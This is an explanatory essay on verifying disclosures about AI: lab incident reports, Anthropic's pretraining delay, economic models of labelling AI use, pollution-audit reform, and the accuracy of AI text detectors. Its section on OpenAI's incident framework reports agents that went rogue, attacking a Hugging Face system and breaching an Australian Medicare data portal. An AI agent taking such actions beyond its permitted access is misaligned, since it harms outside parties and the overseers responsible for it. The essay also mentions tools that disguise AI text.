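Like the STREAM checklist, the index assesses what a company reports, not whether the information is true or the tests were sound. Still, detail makes a false statement riskier for the company, because an employee or customer may know enough to contradict a specific figure.

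### Reporting one's own failures

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing misbehavior by its AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. It began with six incidents (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). The company was also introducing a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The best-known earlier case was an agent's attack on a system belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Gibson (2026, *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*).

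Four more incidents followed in October, involving financial, medical and government data. By then OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

These disclosures deserve more belief than a favourable test result, because a company gains little by inventing an attack by its own product on somebody else's computers, just as an author gains little by falsely claiming to have used AI. Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its models are less damaging admissions. In the cases it described in September 2026, the wrongdoers were customers, and the reports also show that the company caught them. One case was a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) cites it as an example of useful disclosure.

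OpenAI's admissions may be true and still give outsiders a poor idea of how often its agents misbehave, because nobody outside knows how many incidents there were. A laboratory can disclose only what it has noticed. Suppose two laboratories each have 40 incidents caused by their agents in a year. One monitors its agents well, notices 24 incidents and publishes 19. The other notices four and publishes all four. The second looks almost five times as safe, although its agents caused just as many incidents. If customers and regulators judge laboratories by the number of incidents they report, they will reward the one with worse monitoring.

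Prompt disclosure also matters, especially to the victims. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government did not learn of it until September, Information Age reported that November. The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident completely unacceptable.

Forlini reports that OpenAI rated two of the October incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened. Such a delay could come from weak monitoring or from a decision to withhold a known breach. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing when the company first noticed, and that date is in the company's own records. Attacks on outsiders carry some risk of exposure, because the owner of the affected system might find the breach independently. When an agent misbehaves only inside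 the laboratory, there is no outside victim who could complain.

### The delay that outsiders cannot see

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei said the company wanted time to protect the weights better and improve the model's alignment, meaning how well it follows human intentions and values. The delay could last longer if progress was unsatisfactory (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

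| Statement | What an outsider can see | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| No general release of new frontier models for now | Whether a model appears | Nothing more |
| Pretraining moved from November to January | Nothing directly | Computing records, and the schedule from before the decision |
| More than 100 additional staff moving to safety work | Some job changes and what staff say | Staff records |
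| No safety or security incident prompted the delay | Nothing, unless an incident comes to light | The company's full incident records |
| A 14-day wait before using each new frontier model for research on more capable models | Nothing | Records of how staff use the model |

Verifying a delay requires knowing what the company would otherwise have done. Even an inspector who confirmed that no pretraining took place in December would not know whether Anthropic had ever planned any. One reader of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining one group of models and needed the time for later stages of training anyway. No public evidence supports this or rules it out.

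Another reader replied that somebody would blow the whistle on such a deception. That is a reasonable argument if the deception is an outright lie. If each employee has a 2 per cent chance of blowing the whistle, as assumed earlier, a secret known to 100 employees has an 87 per cent chance of coming out. But that calculation assumes employees decide independently, and colleagues have common loyalties and often own shares in the company. And if the pause was real but would have happened anyway, employees outside the planning team might see nothing wrong.

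*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent after the announcement. This complicates the idea that the delay was a costly signal. Losing weeks in a close race is a real sacrifice, but if investors reward the announcement, a company could benefit from announcing a delay without actually losing the time. One morning's share price is weak evidence, though, and some investors may have been reacting to rumours that weekend about an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption.

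Anthropic had sold shares to the public that month, which gives it a new reason to be accurate. Investors who buy shares because of a false statement about training could sue, and the SEC could investigate, as it did with companies that exaggerated their use of AI. A staff move is also harder to fake than a date, because the staff know which jobs they are doing.

Even if every word is true, the delay may matter less than it sounds. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that it will postpone dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. He expects more from the 14-day wait, which would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout the coming period of rapid progress. In *Dario Amodei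 quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers even this hopelessly inadequate. The promise, which he quotes, applies to each model "that advances the frontier of capabilities", and Anthropic describes it as an experiment, so the company will decide which models count and when the experiment ends.

### What keeps laboratories candid?

Employees are probably the strongest influence. They see what outsiders cannot, and laboratories compete hard to hire them. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices attracted them. Once a few have done so, he says, the other companies become much more interested in those practices. He has an obvious interest in this account, but the mechanism is plausible, and it also works against Anthropic.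 Several prominent safety researchers have broken with the company in recent months, and Nolan reports that a former employee who had resigned over safety spoke at a protest outside its offices on the day its shares began trading.

Pressure from employees and recruits works only on practices they can observe and care about. Someone choosing between two job offers can ask how many people work on safety, but usually can't inspect the results of unpublished tests.

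Business customers may also encourage openness. The three highest scorers in the 2025 transparency index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses. When a bank builds a service on another company's model, its lawyers ask where the training data came from. The bank has less reason to ask whether the model could help someone make a pathogen, because the harm would fall mostly on other people. Customer pressure should therefore produce more information about copyright and privacy than about catastrophic risks.

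Competition can raise or lower laboratories' safety standards. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy. The 2025 index included five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and all five scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues infer that large companies want to avoid a very low score but see little benefit in a high one. Imitation can spread weaker standards just as easily. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their models' risk relative to what competitors have already released. If one laboratory lowers its standards, those companies can follow without breaking their own rules.

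Laboratories that expect regulation have a reason to adopt good practices early, since they may persuade lawmakers to copy a system that already suits them. Anthropic says it hoped its policy would inform legislation. But the prospect of liability encourages vague language. When a state can fine a company for violating its own framework, as California can, the company's lawyers have a reason to replace "will" with "may". Liability can also discourage companies from reporting incidents, because an honest account of a breach is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue.

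Anthropic says it may redact its risk reports to comply with the law, protect intellectual property and privacy, or keep the public safe. Readers cannot check which of these reasons, if any, applies to a given redaction.

Competition weakens promises to slow down more than other promises, partly because laboratories cannot verify one another's claims either. In the earlier example, an eight-week pause cost a laboratory $800 million, while breaking its promise cost $300 million. Much of the $800 million comes from losing customers to rivals. If the rivals paused too, the cost might fall to $160 million, and the laboratory would keep its promise, but it has to judge whether they will. If it puts the chance that they pause at p, the expected cost of pausing is 160p + 800(1 − p) million dollars, which is below $300 million only if p is more than about 0.78. Laboratories that would all prefer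 a joint pause may all keep training because none is 78 per cent sure that the others have stopped.

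## How much checking does it take to make disclosure pay?

A higher chance of exposure makes novelists, farmers and AI laboratories more honest, but checking costs money and sometimes leads to false accusations. In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model how much checking is worthwhile for a platform such as YouTube, which requires creators to label AI-generated content. The platform in their model also runs an imperfect AI detector and can penalise creators it catches hiding their AI use.

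### When does admitting AI use pay?

The model measures everything against a work made without AI, which is worth 1 to its audience.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| v | Quality of AI work, or what it is worth to an audience that doesn't know AI made it |
| f | Share of that value the audience keeps when the work has an AI label |
| β | Detection accuracy, the chance that the detector classifies a work correctly |
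| k | Trust factor, the share of the labelled value that is left if the platform exposes a creator who hid AI use |
| p | Penalty the platform adds |

The share f depends on the audience. Readers of poetry may care a lot who wrote it, while people watching a video on how to fix a tap may hardly care. Wu and colleagues assume that f is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1.

A creator who admits using AI earns fv. One who hides it earns the full v if the detector misses the work, which has a probability of 1 − β, and kfv − p if the detector catches it. On average, hiding AI use is worth

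(1 − β)v + β(kfv − p).

The platform takes the same percentage and the work costs the same to make in both cases, so neither affects the choice. Admitting AI use pays at least as well as hiding it if

f ≥ [v(1 − β) − pβ] / [v(1 − kβ)].

In this example, AI work is as good as human work (v = 1), and the audience cuts the labelled value by a further fifth after an exposure (k = 0.8).

| Checking | Lowest f at which admitting pays | Poet (f = 0.2) | Illustrator (f = 0.5) | Video-maker (f = 0.7) |
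|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.6, no penalty | 0.77 | Hides | Hides | Hides |
| β = 0.6, p = 0.3 | 0.42 | Hides | Admits | Admits |
| β = 0.9, no penalty | 0.36 | Hides | Admits | Admits |

With the weak detector and no penalty, even a video-maker who would lose only 30 per cent of the work's value by admitting AI use prefers to hide it. Adding a penalty of 0.3 leads both her and the illustrator to admit it, and only AI users who would lose more than 58 per cent of the value still hide it. With the better detector and no penalty, only those who would lose more than 64 per cent hide it. With both the better detector and the penalty, all AI users admit it, including the poet.

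Solving the same inequality for β gives the chance of detection needed to make disclosure worthwhile. With v = 1, this chance is (1 − f)/(1 + p − kf).

| Share of value kept after admitting (f) | Detection needed with no penalty | With p = 0.3 | With p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94 | 24% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 56% | 30% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 83% | 56% | 31% |

The first two rows roughly match the losses from disclosure that experiments found for creative writing (6.2 per cent) and graphic designers (20 per cent). Those experiments measured ratings and trust, not sales, but if earnings fell by the same percentages, a 24 or 56 per cent chance of detection would be enough to make disclosure pay, even with no penalty for concealment. So scientists who knowingly hide their AI use from journals probably either think exposure is unlikely or expect an admission to hurt them far more than it hurt the people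 in these experiments.

### What would the platform choose?

A penalty can also lead a creator to stop using AI. Suppose a work costs 0.5 to make by hand and 0.1 with AI, and the platform keeps 30 per cent of what the work earns. A creator who works by hand then makes a profit of 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. With v = 1, β = 0.6 and no penalty, 6 per cent of creators work by hand, 71 per cent use AI secretly and 23 per cent admit using it. A penalty of 0.3 ends concealment, but many of the creators who were hiding their AI use switch to working by hand instead of admitting it. With the penalty, 43 per cent work by hand and 57 per cent admit using AI.

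Wu and colleagues find that the penalty that earns the platform most depends on how good AI work is. With the same costs and detector, their formulas give these results:

| Quality of AI work (v) | Platform's best penalty | Work by hand | Hide AI use | Admit AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| 1.4 | 0.50 | 25% | 11% | 64% |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0% | 77% | 23% |

When AI work is low enough in value (in this example, up to 1.3 times as much as human work), the platform deters all concealment. When AI work is somewhat better, full deterrence would discourage too much of it, so the platform enforces the rule only partly. When AI work is very good, everyone uses AI, and the platform earns most by imposing no penalty.

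The platform can also stop requiring disclosure and let its detector attach the labels, without penalising anyone. This would earn it about 4 and 7 per cent more in the last two rows of the table. Wu and colleagues conclude that a platform gains from compulsory disclosure only when the quality of AI work and the savings from using it are both moderate.

Compulsory disclosure always reduces creators' total surplus in the model. With v = 1, introducing the rule with the platform's best penalty raises the platform's average revenue per work from 0.218 to 0.251 and cuts creators' average profit from 0.390 to 0.314. The share of creators who work by hand rises from 5 to 43 per cent. Creators pay all the extra costs but share the extra revenue with the platform. The audience does get better information, since the share of works that are AI-made but unlabelled falls from 38 per cent to zero.

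### Where the model is too kind

Wu and colleagues assume that a creator can clear her name at no cost if the detector wrongly flags her work. This assumption matters a great deal because their detector is equally accurate for human and AI work, so at β = 0.6 it wrongly flags 40 per cent of human work.

A creator with f = 0.4 who works by hand makes a profit of 0.2 per work. Using AI and admitting it would earn her 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.18, which is slightly less. If an appeal always succeeds but takes time worth 0.1 to her, the 40 per cent chance of needing one reduces her profit from working by hand to 0.16, and she switches to AI. If she can't clear her name and the penalty is 0.3, a flagged work brings in only 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.02. Her average work is then worth 0.608, of which she receives 0.43, so she loses money because it costs her 0.5 to make. Orélien and his publisher spent weeks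 trying to clear his name, without success.

The platform in the model also cares only about its own revenue. Its decision to stop penalising concealment when AI work is very good makes sense for a business that earns money from attention, but not for a publisher whose readers pay for human authorship. Under compulsory disclosure, the platform never gains from a more accurate detector, even a free one. While AI work is fairly poor, the right penalty deters concealment without one. Once AI work is good, each additional detection lowers the earnings of a work that would otherwise have earned its full value, so a platform may have a financial reason to check badly.

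Finally, the audience in the model never becomes suspicious of unlabelled work. It pays full price even when 71 per cent of all works are secretly AI-made, whereas readers in the earlier market for novels lowered their offers as human authors became rarer. If suspicion reduced the value of all unlabelled work by a fifth, the cutoff of 0.77 would fall to 0.62, and more AI users would admit to using AI. But it would also reduce the earnings of everyone who worked by hand.

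### Fewer inspections and bigger penalties

A detector can scan every manuscript cheaply, but an expert may need hours to go through an author's drafts and question her about them. A publisher could instead inspect a random sample of books and punish the liars it finds severely enough to deter the rest. This is tempting because it could save money. The economist Gary Becker (1974) showed in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, that halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment saves money on police and courts without changing the expected punishment.

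Suppose a publisher releases 1,000 books a year, and each author could save $6,000 by using AI and denying it. An inspection costs $500, and we assume for now that it always uncovers the truth.

| Share of books inspected | Yearly cost of inspections | Smallest penalty that deters lying |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $250,000 | $12,000 |
| 10% | $50,000 | $60,000 |
| 1% | $5,000 | $600,000 |

Larger penalties can replace inspections only up to the amount an author can pay. If she owns $30,000, a penalty of $600,000 deters her no more than one of $30,000, so the publisher has to inspect at least 20 per cent of its books. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, discuss the same problem with employees who cannot afford a fine, and recommend fining the employer instead. The equivalent here would be to make the publisher liable to booksellers or readers, which would give it a stronger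 reason to check.

Mistakes also weaken deterrence. Let e₁ be the chance that an inspection clears a liar and e₂ the chance that it condemns an honest author. If the publisher inspects a share q of its books, lying increases an author's expected penalty by only

q(1 − e₁ − e₂) × penalty,

because she risks punishment even if she is honest. Suppose the publisher inspects 10 per cent of its books, and inspections clear 20 per cent of liars and condemn 5 per cent of honest authors. A penalty of $60,000 then makes lying only $4,500 more expensive than honesty, and the publisher has to raise it to $80,000 to offset the $6,000 gain.

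If that works and all 1,000 authors are honest, a publisher that makes 100 inspections a year will wrongly fine about five of them $80,000 each. If it inspects only 1 per cent, it has to set the fine at $800,000, and it will wrongly fine one author every two years. The average cost to an honest author is $400 per book in both cases, but few novelists could pay $800,000. Polinsky and Shavell point out that people who obey a rule often far outnumber those who break it, so sparing them this risk can justify a much lower fine.

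Very large penalties also make it hard to punish large offences more than small ones. If hiding one AI-written paragraph cost an author everything she owned, she would have nothing more to lose by letting a chatbot write the remaining chapters. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. A publisher might similarly be reluctant to accuse a popular author if the accusation would bankrupt her.

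People with experience of the courts commonly believe that the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity. In Becker's theory, this would mean that offenders like taking risks. A 1 per cent chance of losing $600,000 would deter such people less than a 50 per cent chance of losing $12,000, even though the average loss is the same. A publisher that switched from the second penalty to the first would therefore save on inspections but deter fewer liars.

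### Which claims are worth checking?

A publisher can also save money by inspecting only the claims that a liar would want to make. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied an investor who cannot see how much a business has earned without an expensive audit. If payments to the investor rise with reported profit, the owner has a reason to underreport it. Townsend showed that, if the contract must state in advance exactly which reports will be audited, the best contract resembles an ordinary loan. If the owner pays a fixed sum, say $60,000, there is no audit. If she says she can't pay it, an audit follows and she pays less. She gains nothing by pretending that a good year was bad, because the audit would expose her.

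Claiming "no AI" is like claiming that the business had a bad year, since the speaker benefits if people believe it. Authors seldom invent admissions of AI use, so the publisher has little reason to check them. If 400 of the 1,000 authors admit using AI, the publisher can inspect 10 per cent of the other 600 with 60 inspections, instead of the 100 it would need to inspect 10 per cent of all authors. Each author who says "no AI" is as likely to be inspected as before.

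Townsend also found that random audits can be better for both sides than a fixed rule for when to audit. In his model, though, auditors always discover the truth and have no reason to hide it.

### Who checks the checker?

The Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting factories to hire outside environmental auditors since 1996. Auditors visited each factory three times a year, measured its pollution and reported to the regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under the rules, the regulator could close a factory that broke the limits and strike off a dishonest auditor. But factories paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

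Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system over two years. They randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for the reform and left the rest under the old rules. They randomly assigned each factory in the reform an auditor and paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900 from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random 20 per cent of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned about $1,050 per audit and the least accurate quarter about $700.

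The researchers also sent the colleges to factories still using the old system, to see how honest it was. Auditors had reported that only 7 per cent of these factories exceeded the limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, low enough to satisfy the regulator but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

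The reform cut these false reports by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more pollution at the factories in the reformed system. This suggests that the reform changed how firms behaved rather than simply attracting more honest ones.

Pollution fell too, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, mostly in waste water and at the dirtiest factories. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished offenders. It threatened to close factories or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to clean up, but gave the others very little reason to do so.

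The experiment tested the whole package together, so it cannot show how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The parts probably also depend on one another. An auditor whom the factory can't dismiss may still take a bribe if nobody repeats the measurements. If being struck off would cost the auditor $10,000 in future fees and the chance of being caught is one in five, the factory has to offer more than $2,000 for a false report.

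Duflo and colleagues also warn that the colleges might in time start colluding with the auditors. Two years was too short to find out. The researchers tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefit from lower pollution at $7,300. The regulator later changed its rules. Guidelines issued in 2015 require random assignment of auditors, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study from J-PAL, the research centre to which the four economists belong. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the auditors' work must be double-checked.

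Organic farms still pay the certifiers that inspect them, and a certifier of "human-made" books would face the same temptation to be lenient if authors could choose it and pay it directly. An authors' society could instead collect the fees in a central fund and assign examiners at random. Repeating the examiners' work would be harder. An engineer can measure the same chimney's smoke again ten days later, but a second examiner couldn't watch the book being written and could only reread the same drafts. If the author had faked them well, both examiners would be wrong.

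Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the employer secretly changes what the inspector is supposed to observe and checks whether he reports it. A publisher could similarly include manuscripts whose origin it already knew among the submissions, some of them written by a chatbot and accompanied by fake drafts. An examiner who approved everything would soon approve one of the chatbot's manuscripts, and the publisher would catch him.

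## Can anyone now check whether a work was made with AI?

In tests on texts of known origin, the best AI detectors now recognise nearly everything a chatbot writes in response to a simple request, and they rarely flag human writing. They are much less reliable when a person and a chatbot have both worked on a text. Watermarks, signed file records and writing histories can also help check a claim, but only if someone creates them while the work is in progress.

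### How often are detectors wrong?

A detector gives each text a score, and its user chooses the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. Raising the threshold reduces false positives (human texts flagged as AI) but increases false negatives (AI texts passed as human).

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested four detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020, including news articles, reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels. Four AI models each wrote a counterpart to every passage. These were the errors at a threshold of 0.5, for two of the models:

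| Detector | Human passages flagged | GPT-4.1 passages missed | Claude Opus 4 passages missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.9% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 16% | 37% |
| RoBERTa (open-source) | 95% | 1.8% | 0.6% |

RoBERTa caught nearly all the AI text only because it flagged almost everything. A score of 0.5 also means something different in each detector, so comparing them all at the same threshold is unfair.

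Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a "policy cap", the maximum share of human authors that a user is willing to accuse falsely. The user sets each detector's threshold to stay within that cap, say 0.5 per cent, and then compares how much AI text each detector misses. A publisher that cancels contracts based on a detector's results needs a very low cap, while one that only uses them to decide whose drafts to read can tolerate a higher one.

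Pangram was the only detector that met a 0.5 per cent cap on false positives without missing much more AI text. With a cap of 0.01 per cent, it missed only about 1 per cent of the text from most models. But a single error among the 1,992 human passages would be 0.05 per cent, so in this sample the 0.01 per cent cap allowed no errors. Pangram cost about two cents for each AI passage it correctly flagged, so price is hardly an obstacle for a publisher.

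The research group Epoch AI ran a test with newer models in mid-2026. It collected 495 passages of about 500 words each, written by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists before ChatGPT was released. Three AI models wrote passages on similar topics from a plain request of a few words. They also imitated each author's style after seeing five examples.

| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
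|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages flagged, out of 495 | 0 | 0 | 19 (4%) |
| Plainly prompted AI passages missed, out of 297 | 0 | 2 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) |
| Style imitations missed, out of 297 | 30 (10%) | 32 (11%) | 53 (18%) |
| Missed imitations of fiction, out of 99 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Missed imitations of scientific writing, out of 99 | 25 | 24 | 29 |

Novels are therefore easier to check than scientific papers, at least when a chatbot wrote the whole passage. In the platform model described earlier, a detector that catches nine in ten imitations would also give most AI users a reason to disclose that they used AI.

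Even with no errors in 495 passages, the true false-positive rate could be as high as about 0.6 per cent. Pangram's chief executive, Max Spero, puts it at roughly one in 10,000, according to 404 Media's *Substackers Say New AI Detection Tool Is a ‘Witch Hunt’*. An outsider would need to test about 30,000 human-written texts without an error to support that figure. AACR's check of abstracts from before ChatGPT found a rate more than 20 times Spero's figure, though Pangram has since updated its detector.

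Error rates also vary between tests. Originality.ai flagged 0.1 per cent of human passages in Jabarian and Imas's test but 4 per cent in Epoch AI's, where it flagged 10 per cent of the fiction. In a test by the Authors Guild, Pangram and Originality.ai reliably recognised human writing, while some other detectors failed on every text (The Decoder's *Authors Guild test finds some AI detectors perfectly identify human writing*). Short texts are also harder to classify. Pangram flagged 2.5 per cent of human restaurant reviews of fewer than 50 words. A publisher that wants to know how often a detector will wrongly flag its authors' work should therefore test the detector on its own older manuscripts.

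### How many of the accused are innocent?

The share of accusations that are wrong depends on both the detector's accuracy and how many authors use AI. Suppose a publisher scans 1,000 manuscripts with a detector that flags 0.5 per cent of human texts and misses 10 per cent of AI texts.

| AI-written manuscripts | AI users caught | AI users missed | Human authors accused | Innocent share of the accused |
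|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 270 | 30 | 3 or 4 | 1% |
| 20 (2%) | 18 | 2 | 5 | 21% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100% |

The number of innocent people accused hardly changes, but when AI use is rare, innocent people make up a fifth of everyone accused. If the threat of detection persuades almost everybody to stop using AI, nearly all the remaining accusations will be false. A publisher that has seen a detector proved right hundreds of times may therefore trust it most after AI use has fallen, when its accusations are less likely to be correct.

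Scanning several pieces by the same person also increases the risk of a false positive. An applicant who submits five essays, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, has about a 2.5 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged at least once. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found this pattern in university applications from before ChatGPT. GPTZero and Pangram seldom labelled these essays "AI", but their error rates were much higher when "mixed" verdicts, meaning partly human and partly AI, also counted as AI use.

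### Text that a person and a chatbot wrote together

Many rules let authors use a chatbot to edit their own drafts, so a detector can correctly identify AI-edited text without showing that anyone broke a rule.

Detectors flag AI-edited text much more often when the editing is heavier. *SnapJudge* (2026) introduces a detector for scientific text and compares it with several others. In one set of AI-edited passages, the new detector flagged 3 per cent of those with extremely minor polishing and 41 per cent of those with major polishing. The most sensitive detector in the comparison flagged 8 per cent and 65 per cent, respectively.

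*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found much higher rates for light editing. Neither Pangram nor GPTZero flagged any of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015. After an AI model lightly edited abstracts of the same kind, Pangram flagged 64 per cent and GPTZero 38 per cent. Before any such editing, Pangram flagged 15 per cent of abstracts from 2023 to 2025 and GPTZero 9 per cent. Some of their authors had probably already used AI, so these figures are not error rates.

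The study also ran the AI-written abstracts through software that disguises AI text, after which the detectors caught fewer than 4 per cent of them. When Jabarian and Imas tried a similar tool in 2025, it barely affected Pangram, but GPTZero missed about half of the AI text or more. They expected detectors and evasion tools to keep overtaking each other, and recommended regular public audits. If the newer result holds more widely, an honest author who uses AI for light editing is more likely to be punished than a dishonest one who disguises AI text.

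### How NeurIPS rejected 178 papers

NeurIPS (2026), a large machine-learning conference, has a track for position papers, which argue for a point of view. In 2026 it required authors to write these papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similarly minor changes to the text, though they could still use AI in the underlying research. When submitting, authors had to state how they had used AI and attest that they had followed the rule.

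The organisers then ran the 969 submissions through Pangram. It divides a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and flags each window that it rates as more than 75 per cent likely to contain AI-generated text. The paper's score is the share of windows flagged. A score of 100 per cent therefore means that Pangram flagged every window, but the paper may still contain many human sentences.

Some 273 papers, or 28 per cent, scored 100 per cent, compared with 8 per cent of papers in the same track a year earlier. As a control, the organisers scanned 159 papers on similar subjects from a 2022 conference held before ChatGPT's release, and all scored below 50 per cent.

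Because the detector can flag a large window for a small amount of AI text, the organisers repeated the scan with windows of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring at least 90 per cent fell from 43 to 13 per cent. Part of this fall happened because the scan became less sensitive. Ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT all scored 100 per cent with the large windows, but only seven reached 90 per cent with the smaller ones. The organisers accepted the lower sensitivity to make fewer false accusations, and combined the scores with other evidence.

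| Pangram score | Other evidence | Decision | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 90% | None needed | Rejected | 77 |
| At least 80% | Several papers by a single author, or an author with another rejected paper | Rejected | 79 |
| At least 50% | Authors denied using AI or declared nothing | Rejected | 22 |
| 80 to 90% | None | Rejected unless the authors supplied evidence | 123 |

The 178 outright rejections, 18 per cent of all submissions, normally could not be appealed. For the other 123 papers, authors had until 15 June to provide an online copy with its version history. They had to identify a version from before they used AI, one from just after the heaviest AI editing, and the final paper. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its changes.

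These thresholds were stricter for authors who denied using AI than for those who admitted it. A paper that scored 70 per cent was rejected if its author had denied using AI, but not if she had declared it. That could encourage honesty in later years, but it could not have influenced the 2026 declarations because the organisers set the thresholds after the papers had arrived.

One of several objections to AI detectors is that they may flag permitted uses. The rule allowed "copy-editing", a kind of term the organisers call inherently ambiguous. They classified heavy line editing, restructuring and translation as borderline but permissible. To test whether Pangram would flag permitted uses, they had GPT-5.5 alter ten 100-word passages from the 2022 papers in various ways. Pangram flagged none of the permitted alterations and no passage in which AI had written 20 per cent or less, but it did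 flag the clearly forbidden uses.

Ten passages are so few that a detector which wrongly flags a quarter of edited passages would still have about a 6 per cent chance of flagging none of the ten. But sampling luck cannot explain the difference from *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, because if the true rate were 64 per cent, the chance of flagging none would be about one in 27,000. The two studies must have differed in their texts or in their instructions to the AI for "light" editing.

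For authors, this difference matters more than Pangram's errors on text written without AI. Suppose 400 of the 969 papers involved no AI and 200 involved only permitted editing. If the conference relied on Pangram's score and rejected one in 1,000 of the papers without AI and one in 20 of the edited ones, it would wrongly reject ten edited papers and probably none of the others.

An author in that position would find it hard to answer the accusation. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* notes that detectors' results come without reasons, so the author has no reasoning to rebut. The Authors Guild wants publishers to always give authors a chance to defend themselves, and NeurIPS gave that chance to only 123 of the 301 authors or teams it suspected. The organisers replied that reviewers should not bear the burden of making finer distinctions, and that authors who use AI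 extensively should document it.

### Did Substack's scan button make writers more open?

On 21 July 2026, the newsletter platform Substack added a button that lets readers scan a new post with Pangram. McPhee (2026) reported in *Substack promotes human content with 'scan for AI' feature* that the scan shows readers an estimate of how much of the text is AI-generated. Writers can scan their own drafts before publishing, turn off scanning for any post, and ask Substack to remove a result they think is mistaken. They can also add a statement called "How I make this", which appears whenever someone scans their work. According to Substack, the results do not affect how widely it recommends a post.

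The statement lets writers explain how they used AI, which a percentage doesn't show. Substack quotes one who drafts everything herself and uses AI for clarity, another who writes in a second language and uses it to polish the English, and a third who uses it from research to final draft. The third added that "if a scan flags this as AI-assisted, that's accurate and expected". He had an obvious reason to explain himself, since readers could now run the scan whether or not he did.

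That anecdote is encouraging, but nobody has shown that the button increased disclosure overall. Substack reported within days that many publishers had written statements, without saying how many or what share of flagged writers had done so. Any count would also include statements by writers who don't use AI. A better test would be to compare how often writers disclosed AI use before and after the launch, and to check whether the new statements agreed with the scans.

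In theory, the button could start the unraveling that a bare "no AI" claim could not, because a writer who works without AI can now give readers fairly good evidence by letting them scan her posts. Suppose 60 of 100 writers work by hand and 40 secretly use AI. If all the AI users turn off scanning and only five of the hand writers do, a post that can't be scanned has an 11 per cent chance of being human work, and readers should be suspicious of it. But if 40 of the hand writers turn off scanning because they dislike the tool or fear a mistake, the chance rises to 50 per cent, and the missing scan is much weaker evidence of AI use.

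Many writers dislike it. Monica Hebert, who uses AI, argued that a detector cannot tell who had the original idea, rejected the first version or rewrote the ending. The writing coach Alice Lemee warned that one false accusation could permanently damage a reputation. Sam Illingworth, a professor who writes about AI, told 404 Media that he liked the statements but thought the scores discouraged conversation by starting from suspicion. He also worried about false positives for neurodiverse writers and people writing in a second language. After the first complaints, Substack let writers turn off scanning without first running Pangram on the post.

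### Watermarks, signed files and writing histories

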